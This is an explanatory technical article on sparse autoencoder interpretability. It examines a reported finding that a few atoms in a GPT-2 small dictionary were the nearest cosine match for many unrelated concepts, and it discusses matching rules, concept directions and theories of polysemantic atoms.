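# When one sparse autoencoder feature is the best match for many unrelated concepts

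## Background: dictionaries of features and how concepts are matched to them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can name. These parts form a dictionary, whose entries, called atoms, are directions in the larger model's internal space. Researchers hope that each atom will stand for one concept, such as a language, a sport or a branch of law. To check whether a dictionary has an atom for a given concept, they build a vector meant to represent the concept and find the atom whose direction is closest to it.

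That search sometimes returns the same atom for unrelated concepts. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran it on GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and found that one atom was the nearest match for eight of 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cause could be the model, the dictionary, the concept vectors or the search itself, so it helps to know what each of them does.

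### Features, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

A single neuron, which is one coordinate of a model's activation vector, usually doesn't have one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

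Directions have looked more promising. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the strength of its feature. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and its direction need not line up with any neuron. The idea that real models work this way is a hypothesis, but a fair amount of evidence supports it.

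A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably has use for many more features than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues argue that interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and two neighbours are rarely active together.

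*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives a small example that can be checked by hand. Three features lie in a plane, with unit-length directions at 120 degrees to each other, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, then reading along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so the recovery is exact. If all three features are active with equal strength, they cancel and leave the zero vector, the same as when no feature is active. An antipodal pair, two features on one axis with opposite signs, is an even tighter packing.

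Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but not the only one. Shi and colleagues take two orthogonal features in a plane and rotate them by 45 degrees away from the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, although their directions are still orthogonal. Bricken and colleagues give a different example, in which one neuron can only fire or stay silent, and four features never occur together and each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature alone, the model's average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two of them, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This argument depends on the loss function used for language models. SAEs are trained on squared error, under which the two solutions may have equal loss, so the argument does not show that atoms will be polysemantic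 as well.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If activation vectors really are sparse sums of feature directions, it should be possible to work back from a large collection of them to the directions. An SAE attempts this with an encoder, which turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the two steps are

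$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is atom $j$, written $d_j$, and $z_j$ is that atom's activation, which measures how strongly the encoder switches it on. The SAE rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of atoms plus the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, so $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$. Atom $j$ fires on an input if $z_j$ is above zero.

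Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the activations multiplied by $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Training usually holds every atom at length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the atoms longer and the activations smaller. Even with this constraint, the penalty also shrinks activations that should be large.

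Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the second term, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Their TopK encoder computes a score for every atom, keeps the $k$ highest and sets the rest to zero. Their code also applies a ReLU to the scores it keeps, as Bal's code does, so no atom has a negative activation under either design.

Researchers choose the number of atoms rather than deriving it from the data. For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 atoms. Nobody knows how many features a trained language model has, so nobody can say in advance which size is right.

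### The encoder fires the atom, the decoder holds its direction

Each atom has two sets of weights, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. Row $j$ of the encoder matrix and its offset determine the score for atom $j$, and under TopK the atom fires only if that score is among the $k$ highest. The decoder vector $d_j$ determines what the atom adds to the reconstruction when it fires, but not whether it fires. A search for the atom nearest to a concept compares the concept with $d_j$ and does not use the encoder.

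Atoms with similar decoder vectors usually fire on similar inputs. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that atoms from two separately trained SAEs with similar decoder vectors mostly have similar encoder vectors too. But Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the two kinds of similarity can vary independently even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose two atoms have the same decoder vector, and the encoder uses one of them for half of the inputs that contain a feature and the other for the rest. The reconstruction is perfect, yet the atoms never fire on the same input. Conversely, two atoms with orthogonal decoder vectors can always fire together and with equal strength.

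*Feature Lottery?* (2026) matched decoder vectors between successive stages of training in an SAE with 2,048 atoms, trained on the small open model Pythia-160M. Average similarities were between 0.984 and 1.000 throughout, and even the random starting point matched the finished dictionary at 0.895. The paper concludes that decoder vectors are almost no guide to whether an atom has kept its role. The high similarity between neighbouring stages is unsurprising, since they differ by few updates, but the figure for the random start is harder to explain.

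Bal's own evidence comes from a small artificial model whose true features are known. A well-trained SAE had a close atom for each of the 22 features that the model represented. For two of them, the match was almost perfect, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, but the matched atom never fired on 500 inputs containing the feature. Its fired fraction, the share of concept-present inputs on which it fires, was zero. This shows that an atom can match a feature's direction almost perfectly without firing when the feature is present, though two features in one toy model are little evidence of how often this happens in real models.

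### Turning a concept into a direction

In a real language model there is no list of true feature directions to compare the atoms with, so researchers have to estimate one for each concept. The usual estimate is a difference in means. One writes some prompts that contain the concept and some that do not, records the activation vector for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_c = \operatorname{mean}(x \mid \text{concept present}) - \operatorname{mean}(x \mid \text{concept absent}).$$

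Bal used eight prompts of each kind per concept and took the activation vector at the last token of each prompt. Researchers also use mean-difference vectors for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares these vectors with SAE atoms as steering directions.

The subtraction matters because all activation vectors at a given layer have much in common, whatever the text is about. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), which subtracts the average over 100 ordinary words instead of a set of hand-written negatives, notes that without this step the common part dominates every comparison. The subtraction leaves the average difference between the two sets of prompts, which is mainly the concept if the experimenter has chosen the prompts well.

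Averaging over sixteen prompts always yields a vector, even if it represents the individual prompts poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore checks how closely the differences between single pairs of examples align with their mean. Bal calls the concept direction "the weakest link" of the audit on GPT-2, and that seems right.

### Cosine similarity, with and without the sign

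The standard measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v_c, d_j) = \frac{v_c \cdot d_j}{\|v_c\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Its square is the share of the concept direction's squared length that lies along the atom, so a cosine of 0.5 accounts for 25 per cent of it and a cosine of 0.3 for 9 per cent. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in size (one divided by the square root of 768), so 0.3 is far larger than expected by chance, even though it leaves most of the concept direction unaccounted for. This comparison is rough because neither the atoms nor the concept directions are random.

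Matching commonly ranks atoms by the absolute value of the cosine. Bal's reason is that a feature and its exact negation fit an atom's axis equally well. In practice, an unsigned search also returns the same atom if the concept-present and concept-absent prompts are swapped, even though the swap turns $v_c$ into $-v_c$.

The sign of the cosine matters when the atom is used. Activations are never negative, so an atom can only add a positive amount of $d_j$. An atom whose cosine with astronomy is −0.7 therefore moves the reconstruction away from astronomy when it fires. In an early steering test, Bal pushed an atom of opposite sign the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly zero. The audit's software now records the sign separately from the size. An unsigned search can also match one atom to two concepts at opposite ends of its axis, which a signed search would not do.

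### Two rules for matching

Nearest-atom matching gives each concept the atom with the highest unsigned cosine,

$$a(c) = \arg\max_j |\cos(v_c, d_j)|,$$

and does so for each concept independently of all the others. Nothing stops two concepts from receiving the same atom, and when they do, the result is a collision. One-to-one assignment allows each atom to serve at most one concept and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds that pairing exactly, in a time that grows with the cube of the number of items. Collisions cannot occur under this rule, whatever the dictionary is like, which is why Bal avoided it: the audit was meant to bring collisions to light.

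Papers use "greedy" and "one-to-one" to mean different things. Bal calls nearest-atom matching "greedy", but elsewhere a greedy method builds a one-to-one pairing step by step without looking ahead. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares SAE features across models, repeatedly takes the most similar pair whose members are both still free. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues, 2026) goes through one set item by item, and in its small example the greedy pairing reaches an average similarity of 0.80, while the best possible is 0.84. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses "one-to-one" for a scheme that gives each concept its single best atom, judged by when the atom fires instead of by where it points. That rule does not by itself prevent two concepts from sharing an atom.

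The choice of matching rule appears to make little difference when comparing two SAEs. Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starts. With the Hungarian algorithm, 42 per cent of atoms had a counterpart, and this proportion hardly changed with a nearest-neighbour search. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) replaced nearest-neighbour search with the Hungarian algorithm and found that the two sets of matched features were almost the same, with an overlap of 0.978 (1 means identical).

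These results probably do not carry over to concepts. Many atoms in one dictionary have a near-copy in the other, and both rules will pick a near-copy when there is one. But a concept direction is an average over a few prompts, and there may be no atom close to it. Its nearest atom is then only slightly closer than the rest, so the two rules can easily pick different atoms.

### A worked example

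Take three concepts and three atoms with these unsigned cosines:

| Concept | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Nearest-atom matching sends all three concepts to atom 1, for a total of 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.42 = 1.37. The best of the six ways to give each concept its own atom sends A to atom 2, B to atom 3 and C to atom 1, for a total of 0.48 + 0.40 + 0.42 = 1.30. This removes the collision but lowers the total by 0.07.

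The margins explain why so little was lost. A's cosine with atom 1 is only 0.02 higher than with its second-best atom, and B's is only 0.05 higher, so a small change in the prompts could have changed the best match for either. For C the gap is 0.27, so only C matches atom 1 by a wide margin. Step-by-step greedy matching does badly here because it ignores these margins. It starts with the highest cosine in the table, which gives atom 1 to A, then pairs B with atom 3. That leaves C with atom 2 at 0.15, and the total drops to 1.05.

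If A instead has cosines of 0.50, 0.15 and 0.10, and B has 0.45, 0.20 and 0.12, atom 1 is still the best match for all three concepts, and the total is still 1.37. But the best one-to-one assignment now totals only 0.82 (A to atom 1, B to atom 2, C to atom 3), so removing the collision lowers the total by 0.55 instead of 0.07. Both tables have three concepts matched to atom 1, so the runner-up cosines are needed to tell whether the concepts match it much better than other atoms or only slightly better.

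## The finding: four atoms that matched 22 of 83 concepts

Bal found the collisions while studying how often an atom closely matches a feature's direction but never fires when the feature is present. After measuring this in toy models, he ran the same software on GPT-2 small, and a few atoms appeared repeatedly in the list of matches. He calls this result unanticipated and describes it in one paragraph of a single-author preprint, which leaves out much of what a reader would want to know.

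### How Bal set up the audit

The dictionary is one of a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small that Joseph Bloom released as gpt2-small-res-jb. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, call the set the de facto reference release for this model. Bloom trained the SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each of the model's twelve layers reads from and adds to. Bal used the SAE for the residual stream as it enters layer 8 (blocks.8.hook_resid_pre). It has 24,576 atoms in a space of 768 dimensions, or 32 atoms per dimension.

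Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE atoms with automatically written labels, lists this SAE as a standard one with a ReLU. A ReLU doesn't limit how many atoms can be active at once, whereas TopK keeps only the k largest activations.

Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts from geography, the natural sciences, sports and skilled trades. He chose trades such as beekeeping, glassblowing and cartography because they have little vocabulary or subject matter in common. He estimated each concept's direction from the final tokens of eight prompts with the concept and eight without, then matched that direction to the nearest atom by unsigned cosine.

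In the toy models, Bal counted a feature as recovered if its best cosine was at least 0.90. For GPT-2 he lowered the threshold to 0.5, because the concept directions are only estimates. Only 7 of the 83 concepts reached it.

Eight prompts of each kind is a small sample. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds 1,036 concept vectors, each from stories at two opposite poles, such as warmth and coldness. To test how reliable a vector is, the study splits the stories into two halves of 500 per pole and compares the vectors built from each half. If single prompts vary as much as single stories, an average over eight prompts has about eight times the sampling error of an average over 500 stories ($\sqrt{500/8} \approx 7.9$). Bal reports no comparable reliability check, so it is unclear how far his concept directions would move, or how many of their nearest atoms would change, with different prompts.

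### The collisions

Bal names four atoms that were each the nearest match for at least four concepts. The last column is calculated from his counts, since an atom matched to $n$ concepts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of concepts that collide on it.

| Atom | Concepts matched | Colliding pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 14149 | 8 | 28 |
| 4504 | 5 | 10 |
| 17413 | 5 | 10 |
| 17241 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 22 | 54 |

Together, the four atoms matched 22 of the 83 concepts, or 27 per cent. For atom 14149, the cosines range from 0.30 to 0.70 in absolute value, and some are negative.

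Most of these matches are weak. Only seven concepts in the whole audit reached a cosine of 0.5, so at least 15 of the 22 colliding concepts did not. By Bal's standard, the dictionary has no atom for those concepts, and the atom each one matched is only the closest available.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 atoms and one with 1,536. The larger one has an atom for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest atoms in the smaller one have cosines of around 0.3 with it. The paper treats the "make sure" atom as having no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. That cutoff would be too strict for Bal's audit, which matches atoms to rough averages over prompts and should therefore find lower cosines than a comparison between two atoms, but a match at 0.30 is still a poor one.

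A concept can also have a low best cosine because several atoms represent it together. If a concept direction is an equal mixture of $n$ atoms at right angles to each other, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.30 for eleven atoms. Dictionaries for CLIP, a model that handles both images and text, show some evidence of such sharing. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that matching an attribute to a group of three atoms consistently worked better than matching it to the single best atom. Bal's search returns one atom per concept, so it cannot distinguish a concept that several atoms share from one that the dictionary lacks.

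### Why Bal allowed collisions

One-to-one assignment suits a study such as *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which measures how well dictionaries from different random starts agree.

Bal had a good reason not to use one-to-one assignment. In his toy models, five collisions led him to discover that one atom can represent two features with opposite signs. One-to-one assignment would have hidden this by matching one feature of each pair to a worse atom. He therefore regards a collision as "a finding about the dictionary" rather than noise in the matching.

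This is right for the toy models, where the true feature directions are known and lie on one axis. It is less clearly right for GPT-2, where the concept directions are estimates and a collision may come from the estimates instead. Nearest-atom matching is still the better choice for an audit that looks for collisions, but it doesn't establish what a collision is evidence of.

### Could the collisions be chance?

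Suppose each concept had an equal chance of matching any of the 24,576 atoms, independently of the others. The 83 concepts form 83 × 82 / 2 = 3,403 pairs, and each pair would collide with probability 1/24,576. The expected number of colliding pairs is then

$$\frac{3{,}403}{24{,}576} \approx 0.14.$$

The four named atoms alone have 54, about 390 times as many. Under this model, even a single atom that matched three concepts would turn up only about once in 6,600 audits.

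A search that picked at random from only 63 atoms would produce about 54 colliding pairs (3,403 / 63). The actual search may have produced more than 54, because Bal doesn't say how the other 61 concepts matched and some of them may collide too.

The cosines are also too large to be chance. Two random directions typically have a cosine of size 0.036, but the search keeps the best of 24,576 atoms, so the right comparison is the largest of that many random cosines. That maximum is usually a little over four times the typical size, or about 0.15. The weakest match of atom 14149 is twice as large as that maximum, and the strongest is nearly five times as large.

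These calculations rule out very little, because they assume that atoms and concept directions are spread evenly through the space, which isn't true in real models. In *From Stories to Features*, the direction for warmth against coldness has a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 concepts, whereas evenly spread directions would have a median near zero.

Activations are also concentrated along certain directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that many atoms that fire on a large share of inputs form pairs pointing in opposite directions, and that some reconstruct principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. If concept directions cluster in a part of the space with few atoms, many will have the same nearest atom. So the collisions need an explanation, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer one that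 involves the atom's meaning.

### The causes Bal considers

Bal names three possible causes:

- GPT-2 may store features in antipodal pairs, as his toy models do, with one atom for the axis they share.
- The concept directions may be poor stand-ins for the concepts, so that the collision comes from the way he estimated them.
- The atom may be polysemantic and really fire for several unrelated subjects.

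He writes that cosine matching alone cannot decide between them. He is clearly right, because the cosine doesn't depend on the encoder. An atom that fires on every prompt about astronomy, cryptography or law could have the same cosines as one that fires on none of them.

He doesn't list a further possibility, which is that nearest-neighbour search in a high-dimensional space favours a few atoms whatever the concepts are.

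### Where the claims go further than the data

In the abstract, Bal writes that a handful of atoms were the nearest match for "dozens of semantically unrelated concepts". The atoms he names match 22 concepts in total, and none matches more than eight. The total could reach dozens if he counts smaller collisions or adds up several batches of concepts, but he doesn't say he does either.

It's also hard to check that the concepts are unrelated. Bal names only three of the eight concepts that matched atom 14149 and doesn't say which ones matched the other three atoms. The 83 concepts include several natural sciences, and Neuronpedia labels atom 17241 as responding to scientific and technological subjects. If the four concepts that matched this atom are all sciences, that collision is much less surprising than one between astronomy and law.

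#### Too few directions

Bal also describes the collisions as evidence of "under-splitting", meaning that the dictionary has too few separate directions, so unrelated concepts have to share them. The body of the paper repeats this claim, but the next sentence leaves the cause open. If the collisions might come from the way he estimated the concept directions, they are consistent with under-splitting but not yet evidence of it.

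There is some evidence against it for cryptography. Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied the same SAE at the same layer while investigating why GPT-2 small fails at the simple task of completing sentences in which one person gives something to another. They found that atom 17491 fires strongly when the object is "the keys" and hardly ever for the seven other objects they used. Its automatic labels describe it as an atom for encryption and cryptographic keys.

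So the dictionary has an atom for at least part of cryptography, but the atom nearest to Bal's cryptography direction was 14149. The match therefore cannot be due simply to the dictionary having no cryptography-related atom. However, atom 17491 may respond to the word "keys" more than to the subject, and Bal's prompts may not have ended on a token where it would fire.

#### Prompt templates

Bal claims to have ruled out prompt templates as the cause with "a controlled negative case". This appears to be a batch of 73 concepts, which extended an earlier set with prompts about individual countries. Every country used the same eight sentences with only the name changed. This batch had a visibly higher collision rate, and fewer of its concepts reached the cosine bar. Bal concluded that templates make concept directions resemble each other, and he wrote most of the prompts for the 83-concept batch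 by hand.

The result shows that the wording of prompts can cause collisions. The batch of 73 has fewer pairs of concepts than the batch of 83 (2,628 against 3,403), so its size can't explain its higher collision rate. Bal can fairly say that his country template did not produce the collisions among hand-written prompts, but those prompts may still share something else, such as length, style or ending.

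The comparison is also not well controlled. The added concepts were all countries, which are related in meaning and might share atoms without any template. To separate the two effects, he would have to write prompts for the same countries with and without the template. He gives no collision count for this batch, so "visibly higher" could mean a small difference or a large one.

#### Three batches of concepts

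The same few atoms recurred in three batches of 33, 48 and 83 concepts, which is Bal's strongest argument that the result is no accident. This evidence is weaker if the batches overlap, and Bal doesn't say whether they do.

Nearest-atom matching handles each concept separately, so a concept with unchanged prompts gets the same atom in every batch that contains it. If the batch of 83 includes the earlier 48, and those include the first 33, then any collision in the first batch must reappear in the other two, and its recurrence would not count as a replication. New evidence would come only from the 15 concepts added in the second batch and the 35 added in the third.

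If the batches have no concepts in common, Bal tested 164 concepts, and the recurrence is good evidence that these atoms tend to match concept directions built in this way. A lack of overlap would also make "dozens" more plausible. But some overlap seems likely. Bal calls the batches independently constructed, but he also describes them as growing in size and diversity, and he built the batch of 73 by extending an existing set.

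Even separate batches would not rule out every flaw in the method. One person wrote all the prompts using the same procedure, so that person's writing habits could affect all three batches.

### What Bal does not report

The most useful missing numbers are the eight cosines for atom 14149, each with its concept and sign. Bal gives only the range. "Both signs" could mean seven positive cosines and one negative, or four of each. A search that took the sign into account would leave seven concepts on the atom in the first case and four in the second.

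He also doesn't report the runner-up atoms, so it is unclear whether atom 14149 was much closer to astronomy than any other atom or only slightly closer. This matters because a small lead in a dictionary of 24,576 atoms can easily depend on the prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked atoms by how differently they fired on failed and successful trials, not by cosine, and their top three had effect sizes of 2.93, 2.90 and 2.89. When they generated the prompts with five different random seeds, atom 17491 came first in only one run.

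Bal also doesn't report fired fractions for the colliding concepts. He summarises firing only for the seven concepts that reached the cosine bar, one of which had an atom that never fired, and he doesn't say whether any of the seven were among the 22. So for most of the colliding concepts, there is no published evidence that the shared atom responds to them.

The audit covers one layer of one model and uses one cosine bar, though Bal recommends reporting such results at several layers and several bars, "never as a single number". In his limitations section, he still says that every quantitative claim in the paper comes from toy models. That is no longer true, perhaps because he added the GPT-2 audit after writing the section. He lists no limitations specific to the collisions.

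Much of this should be easy to fix. Bal has published the code, which he says writes every number in the paper to a results file. The GPT-2 audit runs on a free cloud GPU. Anyone with the original prompts could recompute the cosines, list the runner-up atoms and check whether atom 14149 fires.

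## First view: the atom has several unrelated meanings

The simplest explanation of a collision is that the shared atom responds to all the concepts that matched it. On this view, atom 14149 fires on text about astronomy, cryptography and law, and its direction is a compromise between the directions for those concepts. SAE atoms can be polysemantic in this way, even though SAEs are meant to remove polysemanticity, because the loss function rewards accurate reconstruction with few active atoms and doesn't measure whether each atom has one meaning.

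### Why rare features can share an atom at little cost

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, never occur together, and have strength 1 when they occur. Each appears on a small share $p$ of inputs, and the SAE has only one atom for both. If the atom points along the first feature, it reconstructs that feature perfectly and the second not at all, so the expected squared error is $p$. If the atom points halfway between them, it fires on both and recovers half of each one's squared length, so the expected squared error is $2p \times \tfrac{1}{2} = p$.

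The two errors are also equal for eight such features. An atom for one of them leaves an error of $7p$, and an atom at their mean recovers an eighth of each, which leaves $8p \times \tfrac{7}{8} = 7p$. So reconstruction error alone does not favor the atom with one meaning.

Two things can break the tie in favour of an atom for a single feature. If one feature is more common than the others, an atom for it alone leaves less error. The mixture also fires on more inputs, so it incurs a larger penalty on total activation. Both effects shrink in proportion to $p$, so for very rare topics they are small compared with what the SAE can gain elsewhere. Merging rare features therefore adds little to the loss, but this doesn't show that SAEs actually merge them.

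An SAE may also keep features apart more easily when they are rare. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which Cui and colleagues found that SAEs recover every true feature only if those features are extremely sparse.

### Why features that occur together merge

If the two features sometimes occur together, the halfway atom leaves less error than the atom for one feature. When each feature appears on a share $p$ of inputs, including a share $q$ where both appear, the atom for one feature leaves an error of $p$ and the halfway atom leaves $p - q$.

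Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) develop this idea into a theory in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They describe an SAE by its rate (the average number of active atoms), its distortion (the squared reconstruction error) and its polysemanticity. To measure polysemanticity, they take each atom's highest squared cosine with any true concept, subtract it from one, and average over atoms. An atom that points exactly along one concept scores 0, and an atom that mixes eight orthogonal concepts equally scores 0.875.

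They prove that a tighter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate or distortion. This is almost true by definition, since restricting the choice of SAEs cannot improve the best one. Their more interesting result shows when a polysemantic SAE is strictly better, in a simplified model where concepts are orthogonal and each atom is a plain sum of concepts.

Take three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and an SAE with two atoms, one for $j$ and one for $k$. Replacing the atom for $j$ with a joint atom for $i$ and $j$ reduces the error if

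$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk},$$

where each $p$ is the share of inputs that contain exactly the concepts in its subscript. The left side is how often $j$ occurs with $i$, and the right side is how often it occurs without $i$. So this merger pays if $i$ is present in more than half of the inputs that contain $j$.

The paper also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions and an average of about 0.6 concepts per sample. It varied the number of active atoms from one to eight and the strength of a penalty on polysemanticity, using seven random seeds. As the theory predicts, SAEs with less polysemanticity had larger errors or needed more active atoms. In a smaller example with four concepts and three atoms, the atoms started out nearly monosemantic and rotated into mixtures during training.

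This is good evidence that training can produce polysemantic atoms, but it doesn't fit Bal's collisions well. It is unlikely that more than half of texts about law are also about astronomy. In the simplified model, a joint atom fires only when both concepts are present, so an atom for two subjects that never appear together would never fire.

### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found similar mixing in SAEs with fewer atoms than there are features. They call it hedging, because the atom represents two features imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

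Their smallest example has one atom and two orthogonal features. The first feature appears on 25 per cent of inputs, and the second appears only alongside it, on a fifth of those inputs. The atom should represent the first feature alone, but its cosine with the second was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. Calculating the direction that minimises squared error gives a ratio of 0.24, so minimising the loss produces the mixture.

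When the two features occurred independently, the atom represented only the first. The decoder's constant offset included the second at its average strength, so every reconstruction contained a little of it. This offset explains why the atom acquired a negative component of the second feature when that feature was less likely in the presence of the first (10 per cent against 20). The negative component cancels part of the offset when the first feature appears.

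A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent the positive mixing if the features are only weakly correlated, but it doesn't prevent the negative mixing. Bal's SAE is a standard ReLU SAE, which normally has this penalty, so any hedging in it would probably appear as negative components.

To measure hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 atoms to a trained SAE, trained it further, and measured how far the old atoms moved along the directions of the new ones. They then subtracted the movement expected along random directions. On the open model Gemma-2-2B, the remaining movement was much smaller in larger dictionaries but had not reached zero even with 65,536 atoms.

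In one case, adding a single atom to a dictionary of 8,192 produced one that responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the largest component in the new atom's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. These two features are clearly related, so this polysemanticity is much milder than that of an atom that responds to both astronomy and law.

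### When too few atoms may fire

A dictionary with enough atoms can still mix features if too few of them are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in *Sparse but Wrong* through L0, the average number of atoms active on an input.

One experiment used artificial data built from five orthogonal features, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so that two were present on average. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved away from the correct dictionary even when it started there. If one feature was correlated with the other four, their atoms acquired a component of it, which was positive for a positive correlation and negative for a negative one.

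A case with two features, where only one atom may fire, shows why. The first feature appears alone on 40 per cent of inputs and with the second on another 40 per cent, and both features always have strength 1. An atom for the first feature misses the second when both are present, so the expected error is 0.4. An atom that mixes the two features equally reconstructs the pair perfectly and recovers half of the first feature when it appears alone, so the expected error is 0.2.

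The same thing happened in a larger experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Every atom in the trained SAE was mixed. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training will move away from it.

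Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that most SAEs in use have this problem. They put the best L0 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at around 200, but values below 100 are very common among the SAEs on Neuronpedia. They estimate the right L0 from the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms, which tends to rise when atoms share components of the same features. This method requires training several SAEs at different L0s, so you can't tell from a single published dictionary whether its L0 was too low.

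They give the example of an atom for French poetry that acquires a negative component of Harry Potter, because the two rarely appear together. That sounds very much like Bal's collisions, but the small size of the effect is a problem. In the toy model, the features were common and had correlations with a magnitude of 0.4. If two topics each appear on a share $p$ of inputs and never together, their correlation is only $-p/(1-p)$, or about −0.01 when $p$ is 1 per cent.

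In the toy model, mixing increased with the correlation and disappeared when there was none. A low L0 could therefore leave traces of many unrelated topics in an atom, but they would probably be far weaker than atom 14149's weakest match, which has an absolute cosine of 0.30.

### Why several meanings could go unnoticed

If atom 14149 had eight meanings, its automatic label and interpretability score might not reveal them, for reasons Zhang and Wang (2026) give in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They argue that a dictionary is useful for explaining a model only if its atoms form a set of "atomic interpretable units". This requires one atom per concept, one concept per atom, coverage of all concepts, no unused atoms and few active atoms per input.

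Most evaluations score atoms one by one and average the scores, with every atom counting equally. Zhang and Wang object that some atoms matter much more than others. They define an atom's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}.$$

They evaluated hundreds of SAEs, including some from Bloom, who released the SAE that Bal used. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 atoms, the ten atoms that fire most often accounted for a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for over 30 per cent. If all 24,576 atoms in Bal's dictionary contributed equally, any ten would account for 0.04 per cent.

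The dominant atoms were also systematically less interpretable than the rest, so an SAE can have a good average score while its most active atoms are polysemantic. For GPT-2 small, sparser SAEs had more dominant atoms in 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and architecture. This fits the worry that forcing fewer atoms to fire makes them take on more meanings, but the correlation doesn't show this directly. Bal doesn't report how often atom 14149 fires, so we can't tell whether it is one of the dominant atoms in its dictionary.

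Rare atoms are hard to check for a different reason, which is that they seldom fire in a small random sample of tokens. Zhang and Wang imagine an atom that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles and fires on about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one on which it fires, so a test on that sample would usually not show whether a label that mentions only Socrates is wrong.

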